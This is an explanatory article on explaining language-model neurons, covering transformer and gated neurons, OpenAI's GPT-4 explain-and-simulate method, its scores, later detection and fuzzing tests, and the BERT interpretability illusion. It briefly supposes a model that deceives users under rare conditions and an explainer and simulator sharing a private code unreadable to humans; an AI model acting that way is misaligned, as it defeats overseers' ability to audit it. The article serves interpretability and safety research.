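# Explaining every neuron of a language model, and using weaker models to explain stronger ones

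## What a neuron is and what explaining all of them would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Much of the computation happens in small units called neurons, and a big model has more than a million of them. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can calculate what each neuron does on any input. But nobody can tell just by looking at the weights why these calculations lead to a refusal, a working program, or a lie. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives this gap in understanding as a reason it is hard to certify that a model is safe.

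Interpretability research tries to close the gap by looking inside the network. One goal, mostly for safety reasons, is a complete neuron-level explanation, a correct description of every neuron in a model. A model might have learned to deceive its users under some rare condition, and the neurons responsible could be in any layer. A researcher who has described nine tenths of the neurons and found nothing alarming still can't rule out such a mechanism, because it could be in the remaining tenth. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of the field's aims in which Elhage and colleagues observed that people routinely discover capabilities in a model, including harmful ones, years after its training.

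Critics call the project impossible, too expensive or beside the point. The dispute is partly about facts, but some of it probably comes from people meaning different things by "explain" and "every".

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long, and every layer then adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

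r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) the output of its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; "feed-forward layer" means the same thing). Attention carries information from one token's position to another, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. The MLP works on each token's vector separately, and it accounts for about two thirds of all parameters in the kind of model that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities. Because layers only ever add, whatever one of them contributes stays available to all the later ones unless some later component adds its opposite.

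A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. In older designs it had a single input vector. The unit took the dot product of that vector with the stream, which measures how far the stream points in that direction, and then set negative results to zero or close to it. Llama, OLMo, Qwen and many other recent models use gated neurons instead, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe in detail. A gated neuron has two input vectors, usually named gate and up:

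activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

Here x is the residual stream at that token after a rescaling step. SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that stays near zero for very negative z, dips to about −0.28 when z is around −1.3, and approaches z once z is large. The activation is a single number. The neuron multiplies its third vector, the output vector, by this number and adds the result to the residual stream. Only the activation changes from text to text, so Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, think of a neuron as a steering vector (a vector that researchers add to the stream to push a model's behaviour one way) whose strength depends on the context.

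An invented neuron makes the formula easier to follow. Say its gate vector points along "a quantity has just appeared in a recipe" and its up vector along "this text is British, as against American". Its output vector raises the score of "grams" and lowers the score of "cups". With made-up values for the two dot products, the sums come out like this:

| Text so far | gate · x | SiLU(gate · x) | up · x | Activation |
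|---|---|---|---|---|
| British recipe, after "add 200" | 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
| American recipe, after "add 2" | 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
| British news report | −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.5 |
| American news report | −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.5 |

In the British recipe, the neuron adds 5.7 copies of its output vector, which makes "grams" more likely. In the American recipe, it subtracts 5.7 copies, which makes "cups" more likely. In the news reports, the gate is nearly shut, so the neuron has little effect.

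A neuron's positive and negative activations can serve different functions, so some researchers now count them separately, as two neuron poles. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives estimates per pole for this reason. It is an accident of training which pole is positive, since, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, flipping the signs of the up vector and the output vector together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

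The last row of the table has a further complication, because two negative factors also make a positive activation, and the texts that produce one this way need not resemble the texts that make both factors positive. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports an example from the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B, based on about 20 million tokens of text. The neuron's output vector closely matches the token "again". In 67.7 percent of cases the gate was open and the activation negative, and the strongest of these activations usually came just before an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Where both dot products were positive, the researchers could see no pattern. Where both were negative, which happened 17 percent of the time, the strongest activations tended to fall where "again" was a correct or at least plausible next word, as after "once". Collecting only the largest positive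 activations would have missed this neuron's most interpretable behavior. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* traces that practice to the period when models used the older activation function ReLU, which set every negative value to zero, and presents evidence that negative values play a functional role in newer models.

### Features, circuits and ablation

Nothing obliges a network to keep one concept per neuron. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write a layer's activations as a weighted sum of such directions, so a feature may coincide with a single neuron or spread over many. (Some papers use the word more loosely, for any property of the input that most people would recognise.)

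A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. Bricken and colleagues mention one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers have usually explained such neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. They have usually addressed the problem with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations in terms of a larger set of features. Whether a neuron's triggers are unrelated is a judgement, though, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that it can be hard to tell one feature from a composition of related ones.

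Ablating a neuron means switching it off and seeing what changes. The simplest way is to set its activation to zero, but later layers may rarely receive a zero from it in normal operation, so researchers often substitute the neuron's average activation over a dataset.

A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Arora and colleagues test a proposed circuit with two ablations. In one, they replace everything outside the circuit with averages. The circuit is faithful if the model still prefers the right verb about as strongly as before. In the other, they replace the circuit itself with averages and leave the rest running. The circuit is complete if the preference disappears, as it would with everything ablated, because this shows that nothing outside the circuit was performing the same computation.

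### What counts as explaining a neuron

Suppose a researcher runs the recipe neuron over a large sample of text, inspects the strongest positive activations and writes the label "numbers in British recipes". The label describes what makes the neuron fire well, at least for positive activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls this an input-based explanation, meaning an approximation, understandable to a person, of the function from the input to the neuron's activation. Most work on neurons has focused on this type of explanation.

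The label leaves out what the neuron contributes to the output. Nobody could infer "grams rather than cups" from "numbers in British recipes" without guessing, and a natural guess, that the neuron helps the model write numbers, would be wrong. Similarly, a neuron that fires on full stops could make later layers capitalise the next word, or it could add one to a count of sentences, and its label would be the same in both cases. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write input-based labels, lists this omission among its limitations. An output-based explanation approximates a different function, from the neuron's activation to the model's final output, with the effects of the rest of the input held fixed.

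A neuron in a real model can respond to unrelated subjects but have the same effect on the output each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model toward the token "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this when its activation is negative, by subtracting its output vector. An automated description of when it fires does not mention John. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* concludes that an ideal explanation would describe both what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the output, possibly in different words, although the paper tests only the input side.

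*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two claims that a person might make by saying that a neuron represents a concept. The first is that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. The second is that the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles the concept, so that intervening on the neuron changes what the model does with the concept. The recipe neuron could easily pass the first test and fail the second if the model identifies British recipes by some other route and merely happens to have a neuron that tracks them.

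Explaining the neuron also means working out how its inputs produce its activation. Earlier neurons write something to the stream that the recipe neuron's up vector picks up as "British". These neurons may respond to spellings such as "flavour", which nearly always come with metric quantities in ordinary text. The label would then be right on almost every recipe in the researcher's sample but wrong on an American recipe that uses British spelling. OpenAI conceded that its labels described behaviour without the mechanism behind it, and that a correlation may not hold on unusual text even when the label scores well.

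A neuron's weights show part of its mechanism. Gerstner and Schütze compare the directions of a neuron's three vectors without running any text. In one of their illustrations, the up vector and the output vector both point along the token "review", while the gate vector points along "the next word should be a verb". This neuron strengthens whatever leaning toward or against "review" is already in the stream, provided the next word should be a verb. They call this conditional enrichment. It describes how the neuron turns its input into its output, but explaining where the leaning came from requires examining earlier neurons.

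The last part of an explanation is what the neuron does in combination with others. The recipe neuron might raise the score of "grams", yet ablating it might make no visible difference because a dozen other neurons raise that score too. Shone and Dunlap report something similar for factual recall, where making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A neuron three layers later could also respond to the "grams" direction and favour Celsius over Fahrenheit for the oven, an effect that a label written for the first neuron alone would leave out. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) focus on this kind of role. They trace which upstream neurons drive an activation and which downstream neurons use the result, and they treat similarity among the texts that activate the neuron as secondary. Under that definition, a neuron can respond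 to very different texts and still have one function. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of a neuron and still disagree about whether anyone has explained it.

### What counts as every neuron

"Every" can be interpreted just as loosely. The least demanding interpretation is that each neuron has a label, which is already true for at least one model. OpenAI published labels written by GPT-4 for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. By the project's own scoring, the vast majority were poor, and little more than a thousand, about one in 300, reached a score of 0.8 out of 1. Coverage doesn't measure the quality of the labels, since a program could achieve the same coverage by labeling every neuron "various kinds of text".

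Under a more demanding reading, labels must predict most activations. The meaning of "most" matters a lot here because weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs and sends each token to only a few. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those MLPs, the model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 percent. They could also describe stronger firings more precisely. If these findings hold widely, labels that predict only the strong firings would still cover most of what a model uses on typical text.

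Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found less encouraging results for networks that process images. The highest range of a neuron's activations accounted for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and the inputs that produced lower activations were often quite different. Some of the disagreement may arise because the two teams defined strong activations differently. Tigges and colleagues count everything above a neuron's 97th percentile and below its 3rd as strong, which includes far more than the handful of top examples that many labelling methods use. The networks they studied also differ. A claim to predict most activations means little unless its author says whether "most" counts activations or weighs them by effect.

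On the most demanding reading, explaining every neuron means that the labels together predict what the model does. In principle, one could test this by replacing every real activation with one computed from its neuron's label, then running the model on the replacements. Bricken and colleagues set a similar standard for features. In a good decomposition, we can understand when each feature is active and how it affects later computation, and the features together account for a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by loss.

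Labels that look fine one at a time could fail such a test, because so many neurons act at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number ranged from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. If the labels for those 286,000 neurons were wrong one time in a hundred, the model would use nearly 3,000 false contributions per token. These errors might cancel out or accumulate, and testing neurons one at a time cannot show which. Even a complete explanation of the neurons would not explain the whole model, because it would leave out the attention blocks.

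Rare inputs make the loss figure even harder to interpret, because loss is an average. A rise of 2.9 percent could mean slightly worse predictions on all text or serious failures on a few unusual kinds. testingthewaters argues that the choice of texts determines how hard interpretability looks. Tigges and colleagues used their neuron descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This suggests the descriptions are good, but it also means that even a corpus that large did not contain the inputs to which those neurons respond most.

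The recipe neuron could also have such an input. A phrase absent from every sample could raise its activation to 40 and cause the later layers to do something unrelated to cooking. "Numbers in British recipes" would still be a good label for all the text that anyone had checked. Because the safety motive is largely about such cases, having a label for each neuron does not satisfy it, and labels that hold on typical text satisfy it only partly.

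## How one language model explains another's neurons

People can't read through hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers used language models to do it. The approach began with a May 2023 OpenAI paper by Steven Bills and nine colleagues. They used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to the paper's notes on contributions, Nick Cammarata had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders came up with the method for scoring the explanations.

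The method has three roles. The subject model contains the neuron being explained. The explainer reads examples of the neuron's activations and writes a short description of when it fires. The simulator gets the description without the examples and predicts the neuron's activations on other text. The closer these predictions are to the real activations, the higher the explanation's score. GPT-4 acted as both explainer and simulator.

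### From activations to a sentence

The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token. For each neuron, they then picked the five excerpts with the highest activations, as *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes, and gave GPT-4 only those five.

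The Chinese-language blog post *大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining large language models") quotes the prompts. Each line contains a token followed by its activation, scaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. The largest activation observed for that neuron becomes 10, and negative values become 0. One example in the prompt is a sentence about the sense of togetherness in a town. The neuron's activation is 3 on "together", 7 on "ness", 1 on "town" and 0 elsewhere, and a researcher explained it as "phrases related to community". After a few examples like this, the prompt gives the excerpts for the new neuron, and GPT-4 completes a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find". When a neuron is active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, the prompt lists the active ones a second time, which helped GPT-4 focus on them.

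Two of these choices limit what the explanations can contain. The opening words encourage explanations that give the neuron a single job, described in terms of its input. Setting negative values to 0 loses little information in GPT-2, whose activation function never goes below about −0.17, but it can discard half of a gated neuron's behaviour. The recipe neuron from the previous section, for example, would seem to do nothing in American recipes.

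Lecture slides from National Taiwan University, *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), show two neurons that GPT-4 explained well. It described one as finding "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly", and the other as finding comparisons, especially similes. The slides also show two neurons that it explained badly. It described one as finding "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", but a person saw that the neuron fires when there is a misspelling earlier in the text. The other responds when a pattern breaks, but GPT-4 described it as finding numbers, ordinal terms and possessives. In both failures, GPT-4 listed the kinds of token on which the neuron fired and missed the cause in the preceding text.

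### Predicting the activations from the sentence

The simulator's prompt has much the same layout, with the explanation at the top and the word "unknown" next to each token. GPT-4 assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If GPT-4 gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.1, the predicted activation is 7.8.

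Predicting a neuron's activations one token at a time would take a separate run of GPT-4 for every token, so the team designed a prompt that needs only one run. In the prompt's worked examples, the activations are listed as "unknown" up to a random point and as actual numbers after it. GPT-4 therefore has to allow for a number at any position, and a single run gives its probabilities for all positions.

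The main score is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists of activations:

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the neuron's real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A perfect simulation scores 1, and an explanation unrelated to the neuron scores about 0.

Suppose the explanation is "numbers in British recipes" and the text is a short instruction from one. The numbers are invented:

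| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 0 |
| add | 0 | 1 |
| 200 | 8 | 9 |
| g | 0 | 0 |
| flour | 2 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 1.67. The numerator is 55.3 and the two sums under the root are 51.3 and 65.3, so ρ = 55.3 / √(51.3 × 65.3), or about 0.96. The simulator missed the weak response to "flour" and predicted slightly too high a value for "add", but these errors have little effect on ρ compared with the large value it predicted correctly.

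Correlation ignores scale, which is convenient because real activations don't run from 0 to 10. To ask how much of the neuron's variation an explanation accounts for, one first has to put the simulated values on the neuron's own scale. The paper shifts them so that their average matches the real average, and stretches them so that their standard deviation is ρ times the real one. No other linear rescaling fits better. With ŝᵢ for the rescaled values,

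explained variance = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)² = ρ²

In the example this is about 0.91. The share of variance explained is the square of the score, so an explanation with a score of 0.8 accounts for 64 percent of the variance on the tokens tested, and one with a score of 0.15 accounts for about 2 percent.

Suppose the neuron also fires on the word "platform" in British railway announcements, with an activation of 5. The explanation doesn't cover this case, so the simulator would predict 0 there. Adding that one token to the six in the table lowers the correlation from 0.96 to about 0.79 and the explained variance from 91 to 62 percent. Without that token, the explanation looks nearly complete.

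One such token is also easy to overlook in a longer sample. If the sample has ten copies of the recipe line and one "platform", the correlation is 0.93. The explainer was probably shown no railway excerpts, because a neuron that reaches 8 on recipes and only 5 on platforms will tend to have recipes for all of its top five excerpts.

### Which text to score on

The score depends on the choice of test text, and neither obvious choice is good. Random text reflects what the model normally reads, but a neuron that fires rarely may not fire in the sample. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit with two unrelated triggers, Socrates and Los Angeles, that is active on about 0.01 percent of tokens. Ten random excerpts of 64 tokens would contain no active token about 94 percent of the time. The correct prediction would then be 0 everywhere, so nobody could tell a good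 explanation from a bad one.

Testing only on a neuron's top excerpts guarantees some activity but hides what the neuron does when it fires weakly. As a compromise, OpenAI used a "top-and-random" sample, which combines excerpts where the neuron fires strongly with excerpts chosen at random. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give another reason for this sample in *Automated Interpretability*. If most neurons are polysemantic, there may be no short explanation that fits all of a neuron's behaviour, but researchers can still check whether the method explains the main part of that behaviour. This is reasonable for developing a method, but the resulting scores overstate how well the explanations describe neurons on ordinary text, because strong activations are far more common in the sample than in ordinary text.

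Later researchers disagreed about which excerpts to give the explainer. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reanalyses the OpenAI data, reports that the five excerpts with the highest activations worked best, that adding more gave no significant gain, and that including weaker activations lowered the scores. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found the reverse in 2024 for the features of sparse autoencoders. Its explainer produced narrow descriptions when given only the top examples, and descriptions that held up better across all levels of activation when given examples from every level. The results probably don't conflict, because both explainers did best with excerpts like those used to test their explanations. EleutherAI tested on examples from every level of activation, while OpenAI's sample leaned toward the top.

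### Two checks on the score

A good correlation shows that the simulator can guess when the neuron fires. It doesn't show that the guesses could stand in for the neuron. To test that, OpenAI ran GPT-2 with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones and looked at how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

ablation score = 1 − E[ JSD( m(x, n = s(x)), m(x) ) ] / E[ JSD( m(x, n = μ), m(x) ) ]

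In this formula, m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, m(x, n = s(x)) is its output when neuron n takes the simulated values, and m(x, n = μ) is its output when the neuron is fixed at its average. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. E is the average over texts. If fixing the neuron at its average changes the output by an average JSD of 0.010 and using the simulated values changes it by 0.004, the ablation score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the explanation did no better than using the neuron's average.

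Explanations with higher correlations tended to have higher ablation scores, and since ablation takes much more compute, the team used correlation for the rest of the paper. But the two measures agreed only loosely. *大语言模型的解释* quotes the paper as reporting that a correlation of 0.9 went with an average ablation score of only 0.6 on top-and-random text and 0.3 on random text. A correlation of 0.9 means 81 percent of the variance is explained, and for small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error, so one might have expected an ablation score near 0.8. Perhaps the simulator's errors tend to fall on tokens where the neuron's exact value matters more than usual. Whatever the reason, a correlation of 0.9 does not mean that a neuron could be replaced with its description.

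The other check used people. GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and used them to predict activations, so the two copies might come to share a private code that worked for the simulator but made little sense to a human reader. OpenAI had contractors look at the same excerpts, with the activations highlighted, and rate and rank five explanations of each neuron. GPT-4's explanations of a neuron tended to be alike, so the team varied the prompt to get five different ones. On the whole the contractors preferred the higher-scoring explanations, which is some evidence against a private code, at least for GPT-4 as it was then. No one had trained the explainer to maximise the score, and such training would give a code more opportunity to develop.

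### What OpenAI found

The neurons of GPT-2 XL scored 0.15 on average, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, and only about one in 300 reached 0.8. OpenAI described most of these well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". The well-explained neurons were concentrated in the early layers, and scores fell with depth. Lee and colleagues later re-ran the original prompt on a random sample of neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer and the cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator, and got an average score of 0.12.

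Human explanations scored 0.18 on average, according to the Taiwanese slides, only 0.03 higher than GPT-4's. Both averages are much further from 1 than from each other, so the main obstacle wasn't GPT-4's skill at spotting patterns in excerpts. Many neurons may have no short description, or the five top examples may mislead a person as easily as a model. The simulator may also be at fault, because, according to the slides, a precise explanation earns a low score if the simulator can't apply it. The average alone isn't enough to tell which of these causes is responsible. Even the neuron for doing things correctly or properly, listed as a success in the slides, scored only 0.42.

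OpenAI varied several parts of the method to see what would help:

- **Revision.** GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation, the team ran them through GPT-2, and GPT-4 revised the explanation in view of the activations. This raised scores. The slides show a neuron whose first explanation was "all". Other sentences with the word "all" produced no large activation, and the revised explanation was "not all".
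- **A stronger explainer.** The average score rose with the capability of the explainer, but slowly, as Atkinson and Feucht summarise the trend.
- **A stronger simulator.** Larger models simulated neurons better, but even the best of them had not reached human performance.
- **A different subject model.** Scores plummeted as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Training models with different activation functions improved the scores.

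The result for larger subject models is the most discouraging one for explaining every neuron of a modern system, because GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards. But it comes from a single method that used short explanations and only five excerpts, so it may partly reflect how poorly that method handled neurons that respond to context.

The benefit of a stronger explainer is also harder to read than it looks. Lee and colleagues suspected that the prompt itself was a handicap, since a list of tokens interleaved with numbers is hard for anyone to follow. Their simplest alternative displayed each excerpt as normal text, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron was most active. It took 959 tokens on average where the original took 2,338. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons went from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 the new prompt made no significant difference,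 and the score was 0.124. Five of the researchers also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-3.5's average went from 3.5 to 4.3, close to the 4.4 that GPT-4 achieved with either prompt. Much of the weaker model's disadvantage had apparently come from the format of the data. (These ratings covered only neurons that had already scored above 0.35, so they say little about typical ones.)

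OpenAI also used GPT-4 to explain directions in a layer's activation space, rather than single neurons. The team started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to match the simulated activations more closely, and repeated the last two steps. In layer 10, the directions they found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The high score is partly a result of the procedure, which searches for directions that are easy to explain. Still, it showed that the layer contained directions GPT-4 could describe, even though most of its neurons scored badly.

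### What the method leaves out

The method doesn't explain a neuron's effects on the output or the mechanisms behind its behaviour, and OpenAI listed several other limitations. The team asked for short explanations, but a neuron's behaviour might be too complex to describe briefly. A neuron could also represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. The method explains neurons one at a time, whereas OpenAI ultimately wanted to explain whole circuits of neurons and attention heads. It also required a lot of computing.

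In the paper, a stronger model also explained a weaker one, whereas a safety audit of the most capable models would require a weaker model to explain a stronger one. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes the team's hope that "smaller trustworthy models" might eventually do this.

In August 2023 the team announced that, because of a bug, it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the activation function they were built for. According to the project's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, the median error in the activations of the smallest GPT-2 was 0.009, and only one value in a thousand was off by more than about 0.17. Errors of this size seem unlikely to have changed any conclusion. Other researchers found more serious problems when they tested the high-scoring explanations, as the next section describes.

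### Detection and fuzzing

By 2024 many researchers had turned from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, and one model can have millions of these features. Full simulation was too slow for that many. EleutherAI measured about 24,000 prompt tokens for simulating five examples, compared with about 725 for its own replacement method. Lee and colleagues also found that researchers outside OpenAI could not run the simulation with GPT-4, because it relies on the probability the simulator gives to each number and OpenAI's interface did not provide these probabilities for that model.

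In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate text on which the unit is active from text on which it isn't. They argue that because a sparse autoencoder's feature is active in less than 0.01 percent of contexts, knowing whether it's active captures most of its variation, and predicting the exact strength adds little.

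They also wanted to penalise explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI's blog post about the project gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every case but also many where the feature is inactive, so it has high recall and low precision. "Stop after don't" has high precision but misses the cases after "won't". Given the broader explanation, the simulator could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation, as long as the test text contains few other uses of the word.

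In a detection test, a language model receives the explanation and a few passages, and decides which of them activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature was inactive. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates on activating and inactive passages. A model that always answered yes would be right on 50 of the 70 passages, or 71 percent, but it would score 50 percent, the same as guessing.

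Fuzzing tests an explanation at the level of tokens. Each passage has some tokens marked, either the ones on which the feature is active or an equal number of others, and the model judges whether the marks are right. In the earlier example, "numbers in British recipes", the model judges whether a passage is a British recipe with numbers in it for detection, and whether the marks are on "200" or on "flour" for fuzzing. An explanation that identifies the right words but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection, so comparing the two scores gives some idea of what is wrong with it.

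Both are easier than simulation, and smaller, faster models can do them reliably. The average of their scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61. EleutherAI treated this as a sanity check, since it didn't consider simulation scores ground truth either.

The blog post reports weaknesses in the cheaper tests. The scoring model failed badly at recognising wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong tokens had been picked at random and should have been easy to spot. Random passages are also weak counterexamples. If a feature is specific to British recipes, telling a recipe apart from a football report proves little, and an American recipe would be a more useful comparison. When EleutherAI asked a model to write new passages from an explanation, a significant fraction of the explanations led to passages that didn't activate the feature at all.

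Paulo and colleagues added three further scores. One measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the activating text. Another uses a small embedding model, which turns text into vectors, and checks whether the explanation's vector is closer to the active passages than to the inactive ones. This was the fastest of all. The last, intervention scoring, deals with output. The researchers alter the feature while the subject model is writing and compare the result with text written normally:

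S = E[ log p(explanation | altered text) − log p(explanation | normal text) ]

A scoring model supplies the probabilities. S is high if seeing the altered model's output makes the explanation much more likely. S therefore scores what the previous section called output-based explanations, which OpenAI's method couldn't assess. For example, one feature makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of input. It got a mediocre 0.6 on detection.

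Detection and fuzzing have since become common. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse explained features, offers fuzzing as a score type called *eleuther_fuzz*. Zhang and Wang still describe OpenAI's two stages, explaining and then predicting, as the standard pipeline. They object that an explanation of unlimited length can list five unrelated triggers and score as highly as one that names a single concept. They therefore limit the length of explanations and have the scoring model rank passages by activation strength. The defect they identify in the older scores is a real problem for anyone worried about polysemantic units, but it matters less for complete coverage, since an explanation that correctly lists five triggers is still correct.

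The argument for a yes-or-no test is also weaker for neurons than for features. A feature in a sparse autoencoder is usually exactly zero, but a neuron in a modern language model nearly always has some activation, and the measurements on Gemma 3 showed that the model may depend on hundreds of thousands of these values per token. A yes-or-no test therefore needs a cutoff for what counts as active. In the worked example, a cutoff of 4 would keep the neuron's second function, its response to "platform", but drop its response to "flour".

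### Explanations by experiment

In all these methods, the explainer works only from the excerpts it is given. It can't test how the neuron would have responded to different text, which is the first thing a person would want to know about the misspelling neuron. OpenAI's revision step partly addressed this, and the team wrote that it would ultimately like models to form, test and refine hypotheses as an interpretability researcher does.

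One of the first systems to work like this was MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built in 2024 for networks that process images. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, a user asks a question, such as what neuron 42 responds to, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could take images as input, writes small programs that call a set of tools. One tool retrieves the images that activate the neuron most, others create new images from descriptions or edit existing ones, and another keeps a log so that each experiment can build on previous results. GPT-4V examines the activations and proposes further tests until it has an explanation.

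MAIA's developers compared it with MILAN, an older automatic method, and with people who had the same tools. For each of the three explanations of a neuron, a fresh copy of GPT-4 wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the neuron and seven of images that shouldn't matter to it. For each explanation, another copy then picked from all 42 descriptions the seven most likely and the seven least likely to activate the neuron. The developers generated the images and measured the real activations. A good explanation leads to a large difference in activation between the two sets. In a separate experiment on artificial neurons, whose correct descriptions were known in advance, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to human-written ones.

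Text is easier to edit than images. Suppose an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, starts from the label "numbers in British recipes" for the recipe neuron. It changes only "flavour" to "flavor" in one of the top excerpts and runs the subject model again. If the activation drops from 8 to 1, the neuron depends on the spelling. The agent then writes an American recipe that uses cups but has British spelling. If the neuron fires there too, the label was wrong, and no ordinary sample of recipes would have revealed the error. Testing the misspelling neuron would take about two runs, one with the typo and one with it corrected. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since used agents to describe the neurons of a large language model, and a later section examines the accuracy of those descriptions.

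Edits like these show only what the neuron responds to. To find out how it affects the output, the agent also needs a tool that changes the neuron's activation directly.

An agent still has to think of the right experiment. A recipe gives it no reason to try a railway announcement, so an agent that starts from five recipes could run dozens of edits, explain very well how the neuron handles quantities and spelling, and never find out about "platform". It would have a better chance if its starting excerpts came from the middle of the activation range as well as the top. But if an input appears nowhere in the corpus, the agent could find it only by writing it.

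## How far the explanations can be believed

A high score shows that an explanation predicted a neuron's activations on one sample of text. An explanation used in a safety argument must also hold on other text, cover everything the neuron responds to and nothing else, and reflect something the model learned. Researchers have tested these properties since 2021, and explanations have often done worse than expected from their scores.

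### A meaning that changes with the text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning that researchers could confidently give the same neuron different labels depending on which dataset they looked at. The study collected the sentences from each dataset that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, taking the top ten each time. (Its "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a sentence, not hidden units of an MLP.) For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora asked what various songs mean. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. In those from novels, characters were pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

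Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top activations and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons, compared with 14 percent of the random sets. They also both found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets from random directions in BERT's activation space. A pattern among the top examples is therefore very weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

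Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together, so they resemble each other whatever the direction represents. In another collection, the furthest sentences belong to a different cluster and share a different subject. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that other annotators didn't.

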